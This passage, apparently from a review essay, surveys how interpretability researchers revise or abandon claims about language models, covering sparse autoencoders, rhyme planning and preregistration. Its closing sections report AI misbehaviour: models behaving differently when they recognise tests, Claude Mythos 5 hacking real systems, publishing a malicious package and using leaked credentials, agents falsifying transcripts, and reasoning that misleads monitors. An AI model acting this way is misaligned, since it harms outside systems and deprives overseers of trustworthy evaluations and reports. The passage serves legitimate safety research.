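Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) turned this experience into a general recommendation that researchers measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards a larger goal. The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by comparing SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable, or what new things a slightly better SAE would let people do.

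The main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but which was recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector, here a direction in the activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not produce a better one, although researchers had hoped for cleaner directions.

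A proxy task can also test an explanation. For instance, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. This version of the policy is close to Popper's demand for predictions that can fail. But success at a task doesn't by itself show that an explanation is correct, as ROME's edits demonstrated.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking for a payoff within ten years discourages the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the policy but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the less it may track the real goal. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could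 score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

### Repairing the dictionary

Other researchers tried to fix SAEs. One fault, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) named feature absorption, appears when a feature that seems to have a clear meaning stays silent where it should be active. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the SAE can lower its penalty by building the information about the first letter into the "short" feature:

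- With two separate features, each active at 1, the penalty is 2λ.
- With one feature that points halfway between the two directions, an activation of √2 gives the same reconstruction, and the penalty is only 1.41λ.

The "starts with S" feature then responds to most S words but not to "short". Someone who used it to detect the letter would miss "short", and someone who switched it off would leave the information about that word's first letter in place. On this task, *A is for Absorption* compared linear probes with features from a range of SAEs trained on Gemma models. None of the SAEs matched the probes, and adjusting their settings reduced absorption without eliminating it.

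The Matryoshka SAE (2025) changes the loss to counter absorption. A small group of features must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on. The smallest group is too small to include a separate "short" feature, so its "starts with S" feature has to stay active on "short" as well. Smith and colleagues thought this method had made substantial progress on absorption. They tested other SAEs on harmful intent, so their results don't show whether less absorption would have closed the gap.

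Smith and colleagues fixed a different problem in their own SAEs, where some features were active on more than about 10% of tokens and often seemed to have no clear meaning. The usual penalty on the number of active features depends only on how often features are active on average, so it doesn't prevent a few from being active constantly. Adding a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency largely removed these features but made reconstruction slightly worse. Interpretability scores, weighted by how often each feature was active, stayed the same or improved. These are improvements to the dictionary, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

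Work on repairs has continued. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts. Both measure absorption, which is the right test of whether a repair worked as intended. Running the repaired SAEs on the harmful-intent task would test whether absorption was what held SAEs back.

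The same training data can produce different dictionaries, a more basic problem that better losses may not fix. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. The newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active, was less consistent than the older design with the penalty above, even at equal sparsity. If, as a defender could argue, each run finds a different sample of a much larger set of real features, then a feature's absence from a dictionary would not show that the model lacks it.

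SAEs also fail the comparison with untrained networks. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got features that scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained transformers. Text has its own structure, and some of it survives in the activations of an untrained network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, because the true features of a language model are unknown. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those known features.

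### Attribution graphs and planned rhymes

Anthropic continued with a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. An SAE rebuilds the activation it receives, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the model's neurons. This one had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how strongly one feature affects another. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

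The researchers were unusually open about what the graphs leave out. Each graph contains error nodes, which represent the difference between the transcoder's output and the model's, and nobody can interpret them. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published cases, which are successes, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The researchers also warned that some of their interventions were bound to agree with the graph because of how the method works, so they gave most weight to changes in the model's final output.

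Anthropic researchers described one of their own results as a kind of "counterexample". When the model gives the French opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to work by changing where attention heads look, but their graphs treat attention as fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later addressed this gap by adding explanations of attention to the graphs.

In the best-known result, Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, choosing each one only when it reached the end of the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing those features altered the final word, but only when the researchers did so at the line break. When they injected a different word's feature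 there in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder misses some plans. While both explanations remain possible, a poem without such features can't count against the claim that the model plans.

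Several groups tested the idea on models with public weights in 2026. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used activation patching, which needs no transcoder. They replaced the residual stream at the line break with its value from a poem with a different rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on a smaller model:

| Model | Change at the line break | Lines that ended with the new word or rhyme |
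|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a new word | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Residual stream, best layer | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Residual stream, each layer in turn | Near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Residual stream, each layer in turn | Near zero |
| Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream, all layers | 0.9% (0.3% with no change) |

Probes could decode the upcoming rhyme at the line break in all three large open models, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored there. The other two took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout.

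Jacopin also injected features at the line break in one setup with Gemma 2 2B. The injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change to match it. The intervention was strong enough to change the text, but its effect faded within a few words. Jacopin calls the overall result a boundary condition rather than a refutation and suggests that planning may need a larger model. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed Ma and Rui's test and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma passed. Until someone explains that difference, there is no principled way to say which models the narrower claim covers.

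The disagreement is partly over what counts as planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) steered 23 open models and concluded that planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. Their steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line. Changing that word's representation may only change what the model later rhymes with, which it could do without choosing an ending early. But they also found that the models' second lines tended to lead towards the intended rhyme even with the first line hidden.

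Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) set a stricter condition for planning, requiring that the plan also shape the words leading up to the planned one. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. Using transcoders on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models did plan over short distances. For example, features for "accountant" helped the largest model choose "an" instead of "a".

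None of this refutes the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. Lindsey and colleagues offered their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, and said they could not guarantee that the mechanisms occur elsewhere.

### A verdict on usefulness

Google DeepMind said that it cut back SAE research because the method, though not useless, did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. Separately, the team thought that current SAEs are far from finding a model's true concepts, if such concepts exist. Absorption and the differences between training runs support that second view much better than the harmful-intent test does.

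The withdrawal meets the standard for legitimacy because the team said which prediction had failed and which hopes it was giving up. A commenter wrote that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Neel Nanda, who leads the team, for publishing the change.

In response to their own result, Paulo and Belrose proposed treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Under this view, inconsistency is no longer an objection to SAEs, but usefulness becomes the claim to test, and the negative results count directly against it.

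Usefulness also varies by task. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many proposed features can't support debugging, because changing one affects several behaviours or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. They also cite a case where SAE features improved a model's handling of regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider such cases niche, because the concept involved is simple and easy for an SAE to capture.

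Google DeepMind still claims that SAEs help people discover things they weren't looking for. There is good reason to limit the claim to discovery, because a linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, while an SAE does not. For example, *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to find specific kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another. But simple methods matched SAEs at finding flaws in datasets, which is also a kind of discovery, so this narrower claim also needs to be tested against simple methods, a test the broader claim failed. Researchers could train hidden goals into several models, give some investigators SAEs and others only simpler tools, and count how many goals each group finds.

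## How the responses compare across the cases

The table covers 18 cases in which researchers changed, defended or gave up an account. "Authors" means the people who proposed the account, and "others" means a different team.

| Prediction | What happened (who found it) | Response | New prediction risked | Who tested it | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-2 name circuit stops working without its three name movers | Logit difference fell 5% (authors) | Repair by addition | Backup heads respond to the loss of name movers in particular | Gong and colleagues | Held; what triggers them is unknown |
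| The name circuit fails when both names repeat | It beat the model (others) | Blaming the test | Restoring the repeat detectors weakens its preference | Untested | Same heads, algorithm unconfirmed |
| The name circuit makes the model's mistakes | It reproduced about 15% (others) | Repair by addition | Changing the object corrects the answer | Zhang and colleagues | Mostly held; many added nodes lack a role |
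| Removing a "keys" feature restores right answers | Accuracy fell (authors) | Withdrawal | None | – | Mechanism given up |
| Two steps explain induction heads | They recovered 35% of the loss (others) | Repair by addition | Three early heads track only the current token | Redwood Research | Held; account incomplete |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | In larger models, they mattered little for few-shot accuracy (others) | Replacement | Models need induction heads to learn function vectors | Untested | Survives, at most, for the loss measure |
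| Induction heads cause repetitive output | No failed test reported | Withdrawal | None | – | Unclear |
| Networks add with the clock algorithm | Some used the pizza algorithm (others) | Narrowing | More attention favours the clock | Zhong and colleagues | Held; hybrids likely |
| Networks add with frequencies that divide the modulus | Many frequencies did not (authors) | Redescription | Much larger moduli need only a few more frequencies | McCracken and colleagues | Held, with one exception |
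| Matrices or cosets explain group multiplication | Neither gave a useful guarantee of accuracy (others) | Replacement | A newly found structure gives one | Wu and colleagues | Held for about half the networks |
| OthelloGPT represents the board non-linearly | Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked (others) | Redescription | Adding one direction changes a disc's owner | Nanda and colleagues, then Baldwin | Held |
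| OthelloGPT completes the board before choosing moves | Late in the game, the moves came first (authors) | Repair by addition, then replacement | Illegal moves come from faulty heuristics | Untested | Heuristics account favoured |
| Edits work best where tracing locates a fact | Almost no correlation (others) | Blaming the test | Edits to lookup layers are harder to undo | Guo and colleagues | Held in some experiments |
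| A successful patch shows what a layer has learned | Patching a random layer worked too (others) | Blaming the test | A residual-stream direction passes a stricter check | Makelov and colleagues | Held; interpretation disputed |
| Each neuron stands for one feature | Some respond to unrelated things (authors) | Replacement | Networks overlap sparse features | Elhage and colleagues, then others | Held in small networks; disputed for neurons |
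| Later neurons read a car feature from dog neurons | None do (one author) | Withdrawal | None | – | Given up |
| SAE probes cope better with unfamiliar prompts | They did worse (authors) | Withdrawal and narrowing | SAEs beat simple tools at discovery | No direct test | Lower research priority |
| Other models also plan rhymes at the line break | Two of three large open models did not (others) | Narrowing | Larger models plan | Ma and Rui | Failed; original claim stands for Claude 3.5 Haiku |

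Authors reported five of the 17 failures in the same paper as the account. Of the twelve that came to light later, authors found two and other people found ten. Those other people weren't always outsiders. Arthur Conmy, for instance, helped write both the original name circuit paper and the one that explained its negative heads.

No type of response was clearly the most successful. Ten cases led to a new prediction that held at least in part, and they include every type of response except withdrawal. In seven of these ten, only the team that proposed the change tested the prediction, and a team can choose which of its predictions to publish. Tests by other people had more mixed results. The "mine" and "yours" description passed, but the dropout explanation of backup heads and the idea that larger models plan their rhymes both failed.

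On a rough count, claims shrink without a change of label about as often as they shrink openly. Researchers stated the new limit for the clock algorithm, group multiplication, SAEs and planned rhymes. In four other cases, the old wording now covers a smaller claim:

- Only half of the eight "backup name movers" behaved much like name movers.
- "The circuit for the name task" depends on particular prompts and a particular ablation.
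- Induction heads keep their link to "in-context learning", although the evidence for a leading role now comes only from the loss measure.
- A 2025 paper still describes OthelloGPT as working in two steps.

Researchers issued four formal withdrawals and specified what they were giving up in three of them. Only the repetition paper's authors withdrew the paper itself, and they gave almost no explanation.

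These counts are not failure rates, because the sample includes only failures that someone found and published. It leaves out accounts that teams dropped before publication, accounts that passed every test, and accounts that nobody tested again. Four of the 18 rows also concern the same task in the same small model.

### Habits behind the pattern

Researchers haven't agreed on what score a circuit must reach to pass, so a team can decide whether a score is good after seeing it. Averaging makes a favourable verdict more likely. An average would have hidden how few of the model's errors the published name circuit reproduces.

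Using a single prompt template causes a similar problem, because two descriptions of a part of the model can make the same predictions on every prompt in the set. In a translation example from Lee and colleagues, a neuron makes a model choose the masculine Spanish article "el", and in the test sentences every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Adding a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor can distinguish the two.

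Researchers can also keep using a name for a part's role after the evidence no longer supports it, or base the name on a score that shows only that the part matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between claim and measurement as one of four ways explanations fail, along with estimation error, poor fit, and several explanations fitting equally well.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten papers for the assumptions that would let an experiment single out one mechanism. None had a section stating these assumptions, and none tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, although three checked how sensitive their conclusions were. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so in part.

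The ten papers were not a random sample, and one person coded them. A second audit, of 30 papers, found a similar pattern. However, its two coders read only abstracts and agreed on how much a paper disclosed 57% of the time. Lin and Liu also recorded no falsifiability test in the original name circuit paper, although it reported the knockout that contradicted its account. Their audit measures whether authors test their assumptions, not whether they publish failed predictions.

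### Demands for riskier claims

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) criticized untestable explanations before most of these cases arose. It argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and showed how to strengthen a vague claim.

One example starts with the claim that "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where DNN means deep neural network. Nobody can say what would count against that claim. A prediction that such neurons exist is testable but proves little. A better prediction is that removing them lowers accuracy, and the strongest version also specifies how much. For example, removing neurons that detect curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective those neurons are. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing those combinations should lower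 accuracy more.

Most accounts in the table predict what happens when someone removes or changes a part, and Lee and colleagues agree that causal methods come closer to this standard. But self-repair weakens even the strongest version, because other parts can compensate, so accuracy need not fall in proportion. In an earlier study, Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised neurons during training for responding to particular classes. The networks largely didn't need such neurons, and some performed better without them. A similar experiment could test whether models need induction heads to learn function vectors.

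Lee and colleagues still object that several features can seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to pick the real cause. They also cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to web text. For debugging, they want researchers to identify a stable part of the model, predict the effect of changing it and state what would count as failure.

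Two explanations can both meet these demands, so researchers need further grounds for choosing between them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat falsifiability as an entry requirement and compare explanations by other virtues. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data used to build it. Fruitfulness is the probability that it gives to data nobody had at the time. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this quantity:

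log(accuracy) − complexity

If adding a head to a circuit raises the first term by 3 and the complexity by 5, the total falls by 2, so the head isn't worth adding. If the complexity rose by only 1, the larger circuit would be better and the original would count as easy to vary.

The formula uses only existing data, so a repair designed around known errors can score well without predicting anything else. Its ability to make new predictions has to be judged by the criterion of fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the field has no settled measure of complexity, and different measures can rank explanations differently.

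They think circuit research does poorly at explaining several behaviours with the same parts. They also think SAE explanations may be ad hoc, because researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. They favour compact proofs, but nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

### The case for exploration

Demanding precise hypotheses too early could also hold the field back. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that interpretability is too young to copy the methods of mature sciences. Biologists had to see cells before they could count white blood cells. An experiment that compares two theories is of limited use if both are wrong. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics.

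Olah and Jermyn also distrust single scores, however carefully researchers measure them. Anscombe's quartet shows why, since its four datasets share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different on a graph. Olah and Jermyn's group once changed how it trained feature dictionaries because the statistics looked promising, and found that they were misleading only when it inspected the features. Google DeepMind's regret over comparing SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity supports the same point.

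Some researchers put more trust in what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells showed something real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. Researchers must still rule out other sources for the pattern. When a method highlights important pixels, for example, the pattern may come from the photograph rather than the model.

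The cases support much of this defence. Researchers noticed the object's influence on the name circuit by looking through the worst prompts. But Cammarata and Olah saw real connections in the car circuit and, by Cammarata's later account, misunderstood what those connections did. The defence justifies looking without a hypothesis, but a claim about what a part does still needs a test that could refute it.

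Researchers can do both if they label which results came from exploration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes this argument for preregistration, which means recording predictions publicly before running an experiment. It adds that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones, because a team can easily try variants until one works. Interpretability has the same problem, since another ablation is often easy to run. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues did not require preregistration.

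### Predictions fixed in advance

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learn to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" but lose the rule later in training. They registered 42 predictions before reading the data. Of these, 22 held and 12 failed. The researchers could not score the other eight because a measurement or an edit had failed its own checks.

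Of the predictions they could score, 65% held, whereas in the table above, every new prediction that a team tested on its own revised account held at least in part. The subjects differ too much for a strict comparison, but we would expect this contrast if teams often leave failed predictions they hadn't registered out of their papers.

Li and Sreedhar also tested whether timing could explain one of their failed predictions. After the model lost a rule during training, adding examples of the rule to the training text had not restored it, even at three times the density that sustains it in another body of text. But about a third of those examples had arrived after the loss. They registered a new test that put the full amount of examples before the loss, and again none of three runs showed a valid recovery. However, their predictions mostly concerned behaviour during training, and their analyses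 of individual attention heads were exploratory.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set thresholds in advance for a mechanistic account of a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann then applied the account to four networks retrained with the same input and output weights but different internal ones:

| Comparison between account and network | Threshold | Original network | Retrained networks |
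|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Effects of ablation (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

On the original network, the account missed the first threshold by 74%, and McCann reported the miss instead of relaxing the threshold. McCann acknowledges that passing the other three means little. The account was an annotated copy of the network, so its weights had to match, and the method used to predict effects was mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements.

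Fixing the thresholds also left other choices open. McCann replaced the planned prediction method after it did badly, and also changed the form of the account, the training penalty and the number of test samples. But McCann describes the new penalty as the project's only deviation from the plan.

The retrained networks were a real test of the account, and it failed on both weights and effects (the last two rows are the same measurement for these networks). McCann then proposed that these networks compute the same function in rotated internal coordinates. If so, an SAE trained on one network should work on another after a rotation. The SAE explained 97.6% to 99% of the variance with the rotation, but did worse than guessing the average activation without it. Results were broadly similar in nine larger language models.

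This confirmation is weaker than it looks because a high score doesn't show that two networks share features. Random noise with matching mean and covariance scored 94% to 98% in the bracket network. Setting thresholds in advance wouldn't help either when several explanations pass equally well, as with the XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues found.

### Agents that propose and test roles

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used an agent, HyVE, to automate explaining the components of a circuit that researchers have already located. For each component, HyVE records observations, proposes a role and runs an intervention to test it. If the result refutes the role, HyVE tries again, up to three times, taking the failed proposal into account.

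The evaluation of HyVE used 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles were already known. The best language model chose the right category of role for 79% of components, and another described the circuit's overall task correctly in 83% of cases. Skipping the tests lowered accuracy on the task by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

Proposing roles was the easier part. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its attempts, but its tests were weaker. On a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, Claude described eight roles correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it treated signals that merely accompany the answer as causes of it. Newer models may do better.

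Repeated attempts also make a false success more likely. If a weak test passes a false role 30% of the time, at least one of three false roles will pass 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If no role passes, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. Khan and colleagues recommend leaving failed experiments visible for human review, which would let readers see how many attempts came before a success.

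### Recording a refutation

*Verdict* proposes a standard record for failed claims that includes the original claim, the evidence against it, what remains valid, and whether the failure is total or limited. The record should also specify whether a prediction failed, a result disappeared under a better method, or the supposed part turned out not to be a separate thing. The page lists "disconfirmed" separately from its scale of confidence, rather than as the lowest level, because a refutation is itself a finding.

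Such a record for the repetition paper would have told readers which claims to stop using. But a verdict can also be too strong. The page's sample entry lists the claim that the name circuit is sufficient on its own as disconfirmed, because the circuit's score drops under resample ablation. Researchers dispute which ablation is the better test, so it would be more accurate to record that the score depends on which ablation is used.

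## Whether such explanations can support safety decisions

An explanation with known gaps can still be useful. How much evidence it needs depends on what someone will do with it, and people who make safety decisions about AI models use explanations of their internals in four ways:

| Use | Evidence needed | Cost of a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting what to investigate | Its suggestions lead to real problems often enough to repay the effort | A wasted investigation |
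| Monitoring for a known problem | Measured rates of misses and false alarms on realistic cases | Missed misbehaviour, or so many alarms that people ignore them |
| Explaining an incident | Tests that favour it over rival explanations | A repair that leaves the cause in place |
| Arguing that a dangerous tendency is absent | Good reason to expect the result to hold on inputs nobody has tested | Release of a dangerous model |

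### Leads from activations turned into text

Some of Anthropic's newest tools turn activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study:

1. A verbalizer receives one activation from the residual stream and writes a short description of it.
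2. A reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original. The researchers score the result like this:

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The researchers' natural language autoencoders (NLAs) scored 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

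Many NLA descriptions contain false details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text, so nobody knows how often NLAs are wrong about a model's reasoning, which is what safety researchers most want to know.

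False details in an explanation matter less when researchers use it to find leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. If they had found none, they would have lost some time and been left with an unconfirmed hypothesis.

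They also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. AI agents with an NLA could identify the cause without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But when the agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

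An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms related to the hidden motive, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model did not. An auditor with only the later-layer NLA could have missed the motive, so a description that doesn't mention a problem is poor evidence that the problem is absent.

### Testing whether a model recognises a test

A safety test predicts how a model will behave in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that the model's low deception rate was partly due to its recognising the tests.

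Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that it recognized when it was being tested. According to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were also active when the model read emails that researchers had written to tempt it into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the steering experiment Google DeepMind took as its main example steered the model against these features and against directions derived from contrasting prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers how this affected the model's behavior in scenarios that tempt it to misbehave and in longer audits.

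Under steering, misbehaviour rose in some cases and the model mentioned being tested less often, which supports the claim that recognising tests had kept some misbehaviour out of the results. The claim would have lost most of its support if the mentions had disappeared and behaviour had stayed the same. Because steering of any kind can disturb a model, researchers also need to compare the increase in misbehaviour with the effect of unrelated vectors of the same size before attributing it to test awareness. Good behaviour under steering is harder to interpret, because the model may still recognise the test in a way the steering doesn't affect.

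Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention. Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so they made three changes that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the NLA readings followed:

| Change | Expected effect on readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Higher on tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% for Anthropic's own coding sessions |
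| Steer towards or away from test awareness | Rise or fall | Both happened on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Fall | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, though several differences were within noise |

On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. Any of the three predictions could have failed, so the results are evidence that the readings track something about tests.

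They are weaker evidence about what the model suspects. A verbalizer that recognised exam-like text on its own could pass the first and third checks. In the steering check, the researchers added the signal at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the readings would probably change whether or not the model normally uses that signal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the readings as relative and warn against taking them as probabilities. They flagged a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed awareness, and a different number of tokens would have given different percentages. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* cites readings of test awareness on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. The difference between the two figures is informative, but the 26% doesn't mean the model suspected a test on a quarter of the problems.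 On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, which is further evidence that NLAs miss things.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internals of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Explaining the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed that the real targets they attacked were simulated.

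Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

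If Mythos 5 acted only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence. In reruns starting just before the model committed to its plan, the edits raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, with or without the edits.

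A further test supports the claim that the model was biased. Researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted incoming evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

The original explanation may still be partly right. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the target was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So the model's view of what was real did affect its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. The reruns also began after the model had taken many steps towards its goal, which may have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the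 time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how often the NLA gives the same description when an environment really is simulated. If it does so 15% of the time, 19% is almost no evidence of hidden doubt. A second tool, which did have a comparison group, found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in matched sentences.

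In 4% of the later answers in which Mythos 5 insisted that its actions were harmless, NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation. Anthropic points out that "building a justification for continuing" could simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. For a similar research model, Anthropic compared such answers with ones in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. It found the rationalisation signal in 10 of 210 answers of the first kind and no reliable signal in the second. This comparison could have contradicted the finding, but ten answers are not many.

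Anthropic calls the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own. The new explanation rests mostly on the reruns and on the model's answers to questions. Anthropic says it trusts such answers and written reasoning more than its internal tools. The revision is a good example of replacement because the company named the claim it was giving up and ran tests that the new claim could have failed.

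In another incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the outside investigators had no internal evidence, relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and could not query the main model involved. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and the investigators judged that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had been successfully altered. Evidence from activations would have been harder for the agents to alter, even if it was also harder to interpret.

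### Monitors and their miss rates

A model's written reasoning can mislead monitors as well as investigators. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Lindsey says complete accounts of mechanisms have proved difficult, but Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that turn activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

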